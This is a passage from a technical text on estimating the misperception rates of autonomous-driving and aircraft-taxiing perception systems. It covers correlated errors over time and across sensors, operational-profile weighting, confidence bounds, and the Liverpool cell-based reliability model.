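Nearly all of this evidence comes from data about patients, census respondents and speakers, and the methods will probably work less well on the road. The error rates in these studies are often in the tens of per cent, while a safety claim may concern rates of 1 in 10,000, at which even a large region may contain no errors. Hospital admissions are also much closer to independent observations than video frames are. Finally, driving conditions can combine abruptly, as when low sun meets a wet road, and an estimate built from the separate effects of each condition goes wrong in such cases.

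A driving team could run the same kind of test on its own data by hiding most of the observations from a well-covered region and checking how well the pooled estimate recovers the region's rate. This would show whether pooling works for common regions, but it would show much less about rare ones, which have no reliable rate to check against. Khodak and colleagues had the same difficulty and excluded from their comparison any group with fewer than 40 people or recordings in the full dataset. For a region that small, a pooled estimate helps the team decide where to send test cars next, but the bound in a safety claim should come from the region's own data.

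## When errors occur together in time and across sensors

The rates so far are for single misperceptions, but many hazards arise only when several occur together, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian for a whole second, or when the camera and the lidar both miss the same pedestrian. Multiplying the rates to get the probability of such a combination assumes that the errors are independent. Under that assumption, a camera and a lidar that each miss one pedestrian in 100 would both miss the same pedestrian in one case in 10,000.

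Multiplying error rates gives the correct rate of joint errors only if the errors are independent. Under the weaker assumption of conditional independence, errors are independent once the region is known, though they may be correlated overall. In perception both assumptions tend to fail, and the product is then usually too low.

### Errors at successive moments

If $p$ is the error rate per image, independence over time gives

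$$P(k \text{ errors in a row}) = p^k.$$

Engineers rely on this formula whenever they calculate the chance of a long miss from a per-image rate. Markov-chain analyses of a moving vehicle draw a new perception output at every step, so they implicitly use the conditional version, with $p_r$ in place of $p$.

Suppose half of TaxiNet's use is in bright light and half in the dark. With heading error rates of 8.75% and 46.13%, the pooled rate is 27.4%, and five errors in a row would have a probability of $0.274^5$, or 0.16%. But the light hardly changes between one image and the next. If it stays the same throughout the run, the probability is

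$$\tfrac12 (0.0875)^5 + \tfrac12 (0.4613)^5 \approx 1.0\%,$$

which is nearly seven times as high. Almost all of it comes from the dark half. The gap widens with the length of the run, and for ten errors in a row it is a factor of 90.

The 1.0% estimate is still based on the assumption that errors are independent within the dark region. This is hard to believe because a worn centreline or the glare of a lamp that causes one error is still in view in the next image. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two time scales. Weather lasts for minutes or hours and changes the overall error rate, so regions can account for it. A gust of rain, a low sun or a poorly reflecting object lasts for a few seconds and makes consecutive errors likely even when the weather stays the same.

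Short-lived causes could greatly raise the probability of a run of errors in the TaxiNet example. Suppose that in the dark, an error is followed by another error 90% of the time, and a correct estimate is followed by an error 8.6% of the time. The dark error rate is still 46.13%, but the probability of five errors in a row in the dark is $0.4613 \times 0.9^4$, or 30%. Over all use, it is about 15%. The same two regional error rates are therefore compatible with an overall probability of either 1.0% or 15%, and a confusion matrix can't show which is closer to the truth because it doesn't record the order of the images.

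#### Trying again

Assuming that errors are independent over time also makes retries look more effective than they are. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a run-time guard to TaxiNet that checks the network's internal values and is meant to catch images the network is likely to get wrong. When an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 test images, 17.9% failed the check. The model draws the result of each attempt independently, so the chance of ten failures in a row is $0.179^{10}$, about 3 in 100 million. They take this very small probability of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well.

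But if an image fails because the taxiway is dark, the next image will probably fail too. If each failure were followed by another 90% of the time, the chance of ten failures in a row would be $0.179 \times 0.9^9$, or 6.9%. Aborting is the safe outcome, so assuming that failures are independent mostly overstates how often the aircraft can taxi here.

*The missing link* (2021) presents a method for building safety cases for driving perception. For each hazardous sequence of misperceptions and each operating condition, the engineer must supply a "linking expression" that bounds the probability of the sequence in terms of single-frame error patterns. In the paper's example, a car repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, so it gets the vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. The expression can differ between conditions. For example, an engineer might be able to justify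 multiplying single-frame error rates in dry weather but not in heavy rain.

### Errors of different sensors

Suppose two sensors have error rates $p_r$ and $q_r$ in region $r$, and the region makes up a share $w_r$ of use. If their errors are conditionally independent, both fail in region $r$ with probability $p_r q_r$, so over all use

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_r w_r\, p_r q_r.$$

Now write each rate as its average plus a deviation, $p_r = \bar p + (p_r - \bar p)$ and $q_r = \bar q + (q_r - \bar q)$, and multiply out. The cross terms disappear because deviations from an average sum to zero when weighted by $w_r$. What remains is

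$$P(\text{both fail}) = \bar p\,\bar q + \sum_r w_r (p_r - \bar p)(q_r - \bar q).$$

The second term is the covariance of the two rates across regions. It is positive when the sensors tend to err more often in the same regions, and the naive product $\bar p\,\bar q$ omits it.

For example, suppose two sensors each fail 0.1% of the time in 90% of use and 5% of the time in the remaining 10%. Each has an average failure rate of 0.59%, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint rate of 0.0035%. But if the sensors fail independently within each condition, the true joint rate is $0.9 \times 0.001^2 + 0.1 \times 0.05^2$, or 0.025%, about seven times as high. More than 99% of the joint failures happen in the 10% of use where each sensor fails 5% of the time.

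If the sensors have different weaknesses, so that the second sensor's bad 10% doesn't overlap with the first's, the average rates are still 0.59% but the joint rate is only 0.0011%, less than a third of the naive product. This could happen with a camera that fails in the dark and a lidar that fails in spray, as long as dark and spray rarely occur together.

#### The same problem in software

The covariance argument comes from research on software in the 1980s. To protect against programming mistakes, some engineers had separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. The hope was that separate teams would make separate mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, showed why the versions would still tend to fail together. They gave each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability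 that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. For two teams that work separately, the probability that both versions fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

A variance can't be negative, so the joint rate is at least as high as under independence, and it is higher unless every input is equally difficult. This happens even if the teams never communicate, as long as they find the same inputs hard.

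Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, let the teams use different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independent versions would, as in the example of the dark and the spray. This is a reason to choose a second sensor by the conditions in which it fails as well as by how often it fails.

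#### Majority voting

Berk and colleagues apply a similar idea to three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, so the system is wrong when at least two sensors are wrong. They let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two sensors. When errors are rare, $\rho$ is approximately the probability that one sensor is wrong given that another is.

For correlations of 0.01 and above, the paper uses a beta-binomial model. The model draws an error probability for each measurement cycle from a beta distribution, and the three sensors then fail independently with that probability. In effect, each cycle has its own difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. For smaller correlations, the paper uses another model because the beta-binomial formula becomes numerically unstable.

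In the example, each sensor makes one safety-relevant error in ten million hours and takes 20 measurements a second. If the sensors are independent, the vote is wrong $4.2 \times 10^{-19}$ times an hour. With a correlation of 0.00001, it is wrong about $3 \times 10^{-12}$ times an hour, roughly seven million times as often. The lower the sensors' error rate, the smaller the correlation needed for correlated errors to outnumber independent ones.

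They also work out how much testing a system needs to show that it makes less than one error in ten million hours.

| Correlation between the sensors | Error-free test driving needed per sensor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The 40-hour figure depends on the sensors being independent and on each error lasting a single cycle. At that level of testing, each sensor may make one error in 20 hours. If each error lasted a second, or 20 cycles, errors would overlap about 40 times as often even in two independent sensors, and the system would miss its target by that factor.

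#### How often a camera and a lidar miss the same object

Researchers find correlations far from 0.0001. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes recordings. For each of 187,544 labelled objects, they noted whether both, one or neither had found it. The miss rates and products below are calculated from their percentages.

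| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

In every band, the detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their errors were independent. The four bands average to the top row if they contain roughly 8%, 42%, 29% and 21% of the objects. With those weights, independence within each band would give a joint miss rate of about 23.6%. Distance therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gap between 21.3% and 31.2%, and dependence within the bands accounts for the rest.

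Object type doesn't explain the gap either. For cars alone, the product of the two sensors' miss rates is 12%, but the joint miss rate is 23%. Occlusion is a plausible cause, since a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both sensors. Weather and lighting may also contribute, but Cao and colleagues left them out because datasets record them per scene, not per object.

These miss rates include small and distant objects, so they are much higher than the rates that matter for emergency braking. A detection also counts only if it overlaps the labelled box well enough when seen from above, so a camera detector that finds a car but places it a few metres too far away is scored as missing it. Many of the 187,544 entries are the same objects in successive frames, which makes the percentages less precise than they would be for that many separate objects. None of these limitations obviously explains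 why the gap appears in all four bands.

The overall figures imply a correlation of about 0.4. At that value, the beta-binomial model predicts that replacing a single sensor with a two-out-of-three vote lowers the error rate by only about a quarter. Rare, safety-critical errors may be less correlated than ordinary misses, but confirming this would require measurements.

#### Two networks on one sensor

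Using two networks on the same images is cheaper than adding a sensor, but their errors are even more closely related. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and tiny colour photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference.

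Two networks that differed in all three respects were each wrong on about 10.4% of the letters. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1% of the letters. With the measured correlation of 0.58, both are wrong on about 6.5%.

Gottschalk and colleagues then looked for conditional independence by sorting the images into eight bins according to how uncertain the two networks were, as a measure of difficulty. The correlation between the networks' errors was about 0.25 even in the most uncertain bin, and close to 1 where the networks were most confident. Mislabeled images could explain some of this, because a wrong label counts as an error for both networks at once. Training the networks to make different errors could push the average correlation to zero, but it made the networks perform worse. Showing them different views of the same 3D digit, as a stand-in for different sensors,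 reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to achieve the reduction in testing that independence would allow.

These were simple networks on toy images, so the numbers don't apply to a car. But the experiments show that training networks separately doesn't guarantee independent errors, which matches Eckhardt and Lee's result for programmers.

#### Faults that every sensor shares

Some shared causes of sensor errors lie outside the scene. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in outward-facing sensors, treats sensor errors as reasonably independent under isolated conditions, such as when sunlight blinds the camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. Independence holds less well for software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, and for calibration faults. If the car's software has the wrong position or angle for the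 lidar, it misplaces every lidar detection relative to the camera's, even though each sensor appears to work correctly on its own. Neither testing each sensor separately nor dividing the test data by weather would reveal this error.

### Errors in different outputs of one model

TaxiNet makes two estimates from each image, and Păsăreanu and colleagues treat their errors as independent. If $c$ and $h$ are the true position and heading, and $\hat c$ and $\hat h$ the estimates, their model assumes

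$$P(\hat c, \hat h \mid c, h) = P(\hat c \mid c)\,P(\hat h \mid h).$$

The formula also assumes that the position errors don't depend on the true heading, or the heading errors on the true position.

Suppose an aircraft is on the centreline and pointing left. If TaxiNet makes only one error, either estimating the heading as straight or placing the aircraft to the right of the line, the aircraft only drifts. If TaxiNet makes both errors, the controller steers further left and takes the heading past the 35-degree limit.

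The test counts give a probability of 14.8% for the position error (604 of 4,084) and 4.3% for the heading error (91 of 2,101). If the errors were independent, both would occur in 0.64% of images. The joint rate would be 4.3%, nearly seven times as high, if every heading error came with a position error, and zero if the two never coincided. The position and heading estimates come from the same image, and a shadow that looks like a centreline could well shift both, so independence is hard to defend here.

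Păsăreanu and colleagues say in a footnote that they made this assumption to keep the model simple, and that a confusion matrix for the pair would be more precise. With five positions and three headings, that matrix would have 15 true states and 15 possible outputs, or 225 cells, compared with 34 in the two separate matrices. The rarest combinations would have very few images.

#### Decisions based on many outputs

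A driving decision can depend on hundreds of perception outputs. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein describe a car that divides the road around it into a grid and decides whether to swerve round an obstacle into the oncoming lane. Detecting an obstacle in any one of several cells ahead should be enough for the car to recognise the need to swerve, so Fränzle and Hein argue that the decision can be much more reliable than the individual outputs.

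The chance that a detector misses an entire obstacle depends on whether its errors coincide. When an obstacle covers five cells and the detector has a 10% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all five is one in 100,000 if the misses are independent. But if the detector misses the cells together because it doesn't recognise a tyre lying on the road, the chance could be as high as 10%.

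Positively correlated errors make a system less reliable if it needs only one working part, but more reliable if it needs every part to work. Before swerving, the car in the example has to confirm that there is no pedestrian, car or motorcycle in the relevant cells of the oncoming lane, which takes 635 separate checks. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent false alarms would block 47% of safe manoeuvres, while false alarms that all came at the same moments would block only 0.1%.

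*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) reports a case where assuming independent errors did little harm. Its method multiplies probabilities from a model that interprets images and text, then returns a set of possible states meant to hold 90% of the total probability. With simulated correlated errors, the stated probability of the set stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the true one, although the sets became up to 4.6 times as large as necessary. An error of a few percentage points is tolerable for a 90% target, but it would be several hundred times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

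### Ways to avoid assuming independence

#### Finer regions

The covariance formula suggests dividing use into finer regions, so that conditional independence within each region is more believable. The manufacturer then needs the operational profile and each sensor's error rate in every region. The sensors don't have to be recorded together, so the error rates can come from separate test drives, even by different suppliers.

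The remedy works only for causes that the regions capture. Distance bands left about three-quarters of the gap in the nuScenes data unexplained. Dividing the data by both distance and degree of occlusion would probably explain more of it, but would leave less data in each region. If each region held only one image, conditional independence would hold trivially for two finished networks, because each either gets that image right or doesn't. Such small regions would be no help, because testing both networks on every image already gives the number of joint failures.

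#### Counting joint errors

The most direct remedy is to treat "both sensors miss the pedestrian" as a separate type of error and calculate an upper confidence bound for its rate. This makes no assumption about how the sensors' errors are related, but it requires a great many synchronised recordings from both sensors, with reliable labels.

Suppose the target for joint failures is 1 in 100 million. Two independent sensors would each need an error rate below 1 in 10,000, and showing this takes about 37,000 error-free observations per sensor (more than the usual 29,956, because both bounds have to hold). Counting joint failures directly takes about 300 million observations. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that testing the sensors separately and then showing that their correlation is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test, roughly 270 million observations here. Even a correlation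 of 0.01 would be too high, since it would make the joint rate about 1 in a million.

Splitting the joint rate into two factors has the same drawback:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{camera fails}) \times P(\text{lidar fails} \mid \text{camera fails}).$$

If the lidar detects the pedestrian in each of 300 independent cases where the camera missed one, the second factor is below about 1% with 95% confidence. But a camera that misses 0.59% of pedestrians needs about 51,000 observations to produce 300 misses, and that many observations without a joint failure would give the same bound on the joint failure rate directly. The split saves effort only if the team can collect camera misses faster than they occur naturally, for instance by driving in the dark. The team then has to show that the lidar does as well on those misses as on the others.

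Joint failures are also hard to notice. In unlabelled recordings, engineers can look for errors where two sensors disagree, but this comparison won't reveal a pedestrian that both sensors miss.

A standard way to estimate what two observers have both missed is to multiply what each alone found and divide by what both found. This assumes independence. In the nuScenes data, the camera alone found 8.6% of objects, the lidar alone 22.4%, and both 37.8%, so the estimate is

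$$\frac{8.6 \times 22.4}{37.8} \approx 5.1\%.$$

The labels show that both missed 31.2%, about six times as many. Even that figure covers only the objects that annotators labelled.

#### Error models with memory

To account for errors that are related over time, an engineer can replace the single error rate with a model in which the probability of an error depends on whether recent outputs were wrong. For each region, the simplest such model uses the probability of an error after a correct output and the probability of an error after another error. The dark TaxiNet example used this model with probabilities of 8.6% and 90%.

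Fitting a model of how errors persist over time requires labelled images in their original order, from many separate drives. The number of error episodes matters more than the number of images, because 500 consecutive wrong frames of one pedestrian are a single episode and give little information about how long errors usually last.

In a two-parameter model, the length of an error follows a fixed pattern. If an error has a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, errors last ten images on average, and only about 0.5% last for more than 50. A detector that never recognises people in wheelchairs will have far more long errors than that. Comparing predicted and recorded lengths reveals the problem, provided the recordings contain enough long errors.

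Berk and colleagues avoid fixing the pattern. They let $\lambda_j$ be the rate at which runs of at least $j$ errors occur, so that

$$\lambda_j = \lambda_{j-1} \times P(\text{error } j \mid \text{the previous } j-1 \text{ cycles were errors}).$$

If only runs of ten or more errors are dangerous, engineers can count each of those runs as one event, without modeling how errors follow each other within a run. But long runs are rarer than short ones, so estimating their rate takes more driving. Separate runs also have to be roughly independent of each other, which Berk and colleagues consider reasonable for rare errors over long periods.

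#### Bounds that hold for any dependence

An engineer who has only the separate rates can still say something about joint failures. Two sensors can't both fail more often than the better one fails, so

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \min(p, q).$$

For the same reason, five errors in a row can't be more common than single errors, which gives a bound of 27.4% for TaxiNet. These bounds need no joint data, but they are usually too high to be useful. In the example with two sensors that share a bad region, the bound is 0.59%, and adding the second sensor doesn't lower it.

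A two-out-of-three vote can be even worse. If three sensors each fail with probability $p$ and their errors always come in pairs, the vote is wrong with probability $1.5p$, more often than any single sensor. This pattern is unlikely, but the separate error rates don't rule it out.

Regional rates can tighten these bounds considerably. Within each region the joint rate is at most the lower of the two regional rates, so

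$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \sum_r w_r \min(p_r, q_r).$$

For the two sensors whose bad regions don't overlap, this gives 0.1% instead of 0.59%, without any assumption about how their errors are related. The gain comes entirely from knowing that one sensor works well where the other doesn't. In practice the engineer has to use upper confidence bounds for $p_r$ and $q_r$ that all hold at once.

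## Combining regional rates into an overall rate

The weighted sum used to bound joint failures also gives the error rate to expect from a single detector. Suppose a detector meets 90% of its pedestrians in clear daylight, 9% at night and 1% in fog, and misses 0.1% of them in daylight, 1% at night and 10% in fog. Its overall miss rate is

$$0.9\times 0.1\% + 0.09\times 1\% + 0.01\times 10\% = 0.28\%.$$

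Fog contributes 0.10 percentage points to the overall rate, so more than a third of the misses happen in fog, which makes up only 1% of use. If fog's share of use doubles to 2% and daylight's falls to 89%, the overall rate rises to 0.38%, although the detector hasn't changed.

Moving a share $\varepsilon$ of use from region $a$ to region $b$ changes the overall rate by $\varepsilon(p_b - p_a)$. Moving 1% of use from daylight to fog adds 0.099 percentage points, while moving it to night instead adds only 0.009. An engineer therefore needs to know fog's weight about eleven times as precisely as night's.

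The weights must also be based on the same unit as the denominator of the rates. If the rates are per pedestrian, each condition's weight must be its share of pedestrians. Weighting by driving hours would give fog too much weight if fewer people go out walking in it.

### Uncertain rates

The 0.28% is calculated as if the regional rates were exact. Suppose they are instead estimated from the independent observations below. Each Clopper-Pearson bound has 98.3% confidence, so all three hold at once with at least 95% confidence.

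| Region | Weight | Misses | Rate | Upper bound | Weight × bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | 10 of 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.19% | 0.173% |
| Night | 9% | 20 of 2,000 | 1% | 1.59% | 0.143% |
| Fog | 1% | 20 of 200 | 10% | 15.5% | 0.155% |

The last column adds up to an overall bound of 0.47%. This is pessimistic, because it puts all three rates at their upper limits together. If the regions' data are independent, an engineer can add the variances instead:

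$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_r w_r^2\,\frac{\hat p_r(1-\hat p_r)}{n_r}.$$

The standard error is then 0.041 percentage points and the approximate 95% upper bound is 0.35%. This approximation works acceptably when each region has ten or twenty misses but, like the Wald interval, fails when a region has none.

For a test with no errors at all, there is a simple bound that avoids the compounded pessimism of separate regional bounds. When the rates are small, the probability of a clean test is about $e^{-\sum_r n_r p_r}$. At 95% confidence, the test rules out every combination of rates that makes this probability less than 5%, which leaves those with $\sum_r n_r p_r \le 3$. The worst remaining combination puts all the errors in the region with the most weight per observation, so

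$$P(\text{error}) \lesssim 3\,\max_r \frac{w_r}{n_r}.$$

With 2,700 clean observations in daylight, 270 at night and 30 in fog, the bound is 0.1%, the same as for 3,000 clean observations from the whole mix. But if fog's share of use then doubles to 2%, the bound doubles to 0.2%, because the same 30 foggy observations now represent twice as large a share of use.

Engineers faced this problem in protection systems, such as automatic shutdowns, long before neural networks. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, say that a realistic test should include each class of demand in proportion to how often it occurs. They derive a confidence bound for the common case where the proportions in the test differ from those in actual use.

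### Uncertain weights

The weights must also be estimated from data, but these data are easier to collect because an operator can log the conditions of each encounter without knowing whether the detector was right. Suppose a log of 1,000 independent encounters includes ten in fog. Fog's share is then estimated at 1%, with a 95% interval of 0.48% to 1.83%. If daylight's share changes to offset fog's, the overall rate could be from 0.23% to 0.36%, even with the regional rates known exactly. If all ten foggy encounters come from the same morning, the log contains almost no information about how often fog occurs.

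A Bayesian analysis can treat both the weights and the rates as uncertain. It draws a set of weights and a set of rates from their distributions, calculates the overall rate, and repeats this many times. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, develop a two-stage Bayesian method for software whose input space engineers have divided into parts. They demonstrate it on real web services and discuss its use when the operational profile keeps changing.

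Sometimes an engineer knows only limits on the weights. If fog makes up at most 3% of use and night stays at 9%, the overall rate is at most about 0.48%. Even with no limits, the overall rate can't exceed the highest regional rate, which is 10% here. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) gives a similar result for ordinary programs. It rescales a bound on the failure rate according to how often each segment of code runs, and in some cases obtains a maximum that applies to any operational profile.

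### How a changed mix reverses a comparison

A model can have a lower error rate than another in every region and still have a higher overall error rate. Suppose engineers retrain TaxiNet and cut its heading error rate from 8.75% to 8% on bright images and from 46.13% to 42% on dark ones. They install the new version at a northern airfield, where 20% of taxiing takes place in bright light, and leave the old one at a southern airfield, where 90% does.

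| Version | Bright | Dark | Overall, southern airfield | Overall, northern airfield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8.75% | 46.13% | 12.5% | 38.7% |
| New | 8% | 42% | 11.4% | 35.2% |

The records will show an error rate of 12.5% for the old version and 35.2% for the new one. Anyone who compares only those two numbers will wrongly conclude that retraining made TaxiNet almost three times worse. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Using the same weights for both versions removes it, because the difference between their overall rates is then $\sum_r w_r(p_r^{\text{new}} - p_r^{\text{old}})$, and every term is negative because the new version has a lower error rate in every region.

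If each model is better in a different region, the ranking depends on the profile. For example, a detector that misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 8% at night is better overall than one that misses 1% by day and 4% at night, as long as less than about 11% of use is at night.

The same reversal can happen inside a region. "Dark" covers both dusk and midnight, and a version tested mostly at midnight may look worse in the dark even if it is better at both times. Running both versions on the same images removes the problem, because the mix of dusk and midnight images is then the same for both.

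Deliberately hard tests distort the mix inside a region too. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses tests that divide an ODD into types of traffic situation and use an optimisation algorithm to pick dangerous examples of each type. The failure rate among those examples is not the type's failure rate in normal traffic. Testers can estimate the normal rate with importance sampling, which multiplies each result by the example's probability in normal traffic divided by its probability of being picked for the test.

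Suppose that 90% of night encounters are on lit streets, where the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, and 10% are on unlit streets, where it misses 9%. A tester who samples the two equally will measure a miss rate of 5%. Weighting each lit encounter by 0.9/0.5 and each unlit one by 0.1/0.5 corrects the estimate to the true rate of 1.8%. To calculate these weights, the tester must know the probability of each type of encounter both in operation and in the test sample. If an optimisation algorithm chooses the test encounters, it may not provide the sampling probability.

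### Regions without data

The upper bound on the misperception rate in an untested region is 100%, so an untested region that accounts for 1% of use can add as much as one percentage point to the overall rate. If nobody had tested the detector in fog, its overall rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 1.18%, however many pedestrians the daylight and night tests had included. Supporting an overall claim of 1 in 10,000 without assumptions about untested regions requires that those regions make up at most 0.01% of use, even if the detector is perfect everywhere else.

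Engineers can lower the bound by assuming, for example, that the detector misses no more than 20% of pedestrians in fog. Fog then adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate. The assumption may be reasonable, but it should appear next to the result, because here it matters more than all the daylight data. Engineers can also exclude fog from the operational design domain (ODD), but this reduces fog's weight to zero only if the car reliably notices fog and stops driving itself. Otherwise, the remaining weight is the share of use in which the car drives itself through fog without noticing it.

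Some conditions won't be on any list of regions, but a log can also bound how often they occur. If 3,000 independent encounters all fall in listed regions, the share of use outside the list is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the engineer can add that 0.1% to the bound on the overall rate.

Simulation can fill an empty region if the simulator is accurate enough. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest accepting a simulator if its failure rate is within a set tolerance of the rate on real roads, with a stated confidence. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) end in a near miss. After some improvements, a simulator passes with a tolerance of two percentage points. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios give a rate of 2.83% with a narrow interval. Widening that interval by the tolerance gives a range of 0.7% to 5.0%, at 90% confidence.

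By the same normal approximation, the 500 road scenarios alone give a 90% interval of 2.1% to 4.7%. Using the 50,000 simulated scenarios therefore raised the upper limit slightly. A smaller tolerance would lower it, but engineers would need more road data to prove that the simulator meets that tolerance. In a region with no road data, they can't compare the simulator with the road, and have to assume that it is as accurate in fog as it was elsewhere.

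### The Liverpool reliability model

The regions in a weighted sum can be far smaller than "fog" or "night". Zhao and colleagues use thousands of tiny cells, and a second paper from the group, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extends the method to robots. Their running example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. A classifier labels points in a unit square as red or green, like traffic lights, and the task is to bound the probability that it mislabels the next point.

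The cells must be small enough that every point in a cell has the same right answer. The researchers estimate the size needed from the shortest distance between recorded points of different colours, 0.004013. They therefore use square cells with sides of 0.004, which makes 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

The next step is to estimate how much of the operational profile falls in each cell. Kernel density estimation replaces each recorded point with a small smooth hill and adds the hills up. The total height at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, is the cell's weight. Repeating the calculation on resampled points shows how uncertain the weight is. The points don't need labels, but they must represent actual use. Training data often don't, because developers try to collect similar numbers of examples of each class.

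The misclassification probability in a cell is estimated by drawing random points from it and counting how many the classifier gets wrong. A recorded point in the cell supplies the right answer. If a cell contains recorded points of both colours, everything in it counts as an error. In a cell with no recorded points, the classifier's most common answer is taken as correct, which assumes that the classifier does better there than random guessing.

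Finally, they add up the cells. With $\mathrm{Op}_i$ for the weight of cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ for its misclassification probability, the overall estimate and its variance are

$$\mathbb E[\lambda] = \sum_i \mathbb E[\mathrm{Op}_i]\,\mathbb E[\lambda_i],$$

$$\operatorname{Var}(\lambda) = \sum_i \Big(\mathbb E[\lambda_i]^2\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{Op}_i) + \mathbb E[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2\operatorname{Var}(\lambda_i) + \operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{Op}_i)\operatorname{Var}(\lambda_i)\Big).$$

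The first term in the variance comes from the uncertain weights, the second from the uncertain rates, and the third from both together. Zhao and colleagues tried the method on the Siemens points and on two synthetic sets.

| Data | Error rate on test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by profile | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
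| Sparse synthetic set | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense synthetic set | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

For the Siemens points, weighting raises the estimate because the classifier's errors cluster near the border between the colours, where points are also most common.

The upper bounds are much too close to the estimates. One reason is the assumption that all the cells' errors are independent. If each of 62,500 equal contributions is uncertain by 100%, independent errors nearly cancel and leave the total uncertain by only 0.4%. But if the smoothing is too wide, it distorts many weights in the same direction, and those errors don't cancel. The researchers admit that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it largely to keep the mathematics manageable. The published table also seems to contain a slip, because its "variances" match the upper bounds only if they are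 standard deviations. If they are variances, the bound for the Siemens points should be about 0.88%.

Even that is only half the error rate on the test set. If the test points follow the operational profile, their error rate estimates the same quantity as the weighted sum, so the two should roughly agree. On the sparse set they differ by a factor of nearly ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. The rule for empty cells is a more likely explanation, because a classifier that is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score there, and sparse data leave more cells empty. A safety claim would need human labels for those cells, or the same worst-case treatment as any other untested region.

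#### From points to images

Since an image has far too many cells to test, the researchers first compress each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to represent an image as a few numbers and rebuild it from them. They then estimate the profile in this compressed space. Compression makes the weights easier to estimate, but it doesn't reduce the number of cells that need testing, because the classifier must still handle small changes to the pixels.

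The 2021 paper tested only the cells with the highest weights. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs, it tested 23,000 cells at 6.74 seconds each, or about 43 hours of computing. The weighted estimate was 23.4%, compared with an error rate of 8.5% on ordinary test images. The paper also suggests testing cells until they cover 99% of use and counting the rest as errors, which adds one percentage point to the estimate.

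The 2022 paper samples cells at random instead, and only around recorded images, so its estimates don't cover conditions that nobody has photographed. It also compares ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, but lowered the estimated misclassification rate. The CIFAR-10 misclassification estimates assume that every small change to the pixels is equally likely, but, as the researchers acknowledge, real changes come from things like lighting. If real cameras rarely produce the altered images, the estimate favors networks that handle inputs they will rarely receive.

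They also applied the method to two robots. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. They reduced its images from 196,608 values to eight and left out images with more than one kind of object. Adversarial training again lowered the estimated rate. The other robot was a real ground vehicle that recognised five traffic signs. Here adversarial training cut the average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimated reliability got worse. In both cases the method assessed only whether the label was right, not where the object was or whether the robot noticed it in time.

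The group says it is still hard to learn a profile over images from sparse data, to find the right answer for unlabelled cells, and to know which variations occur inside a cell. Misclassifications can also be so rare within a cell that random sampling seldom finds one, and a limited budget covers only a tiny sample of the cells. For now, the method seems more useful for comparing versions of a classifier than for supporting an absolute claim.

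### Changed weights and changed rates

When a system moves to a new environment, both factors in the weighted sum can change. With $w'_r$ and $p'_r$ for the new weights and rates, the new overall rate is $\sum_r w'_r p'_r$. An engineer who updates only the weights gets $\sum_r w'_r p_r$, which is wrong by

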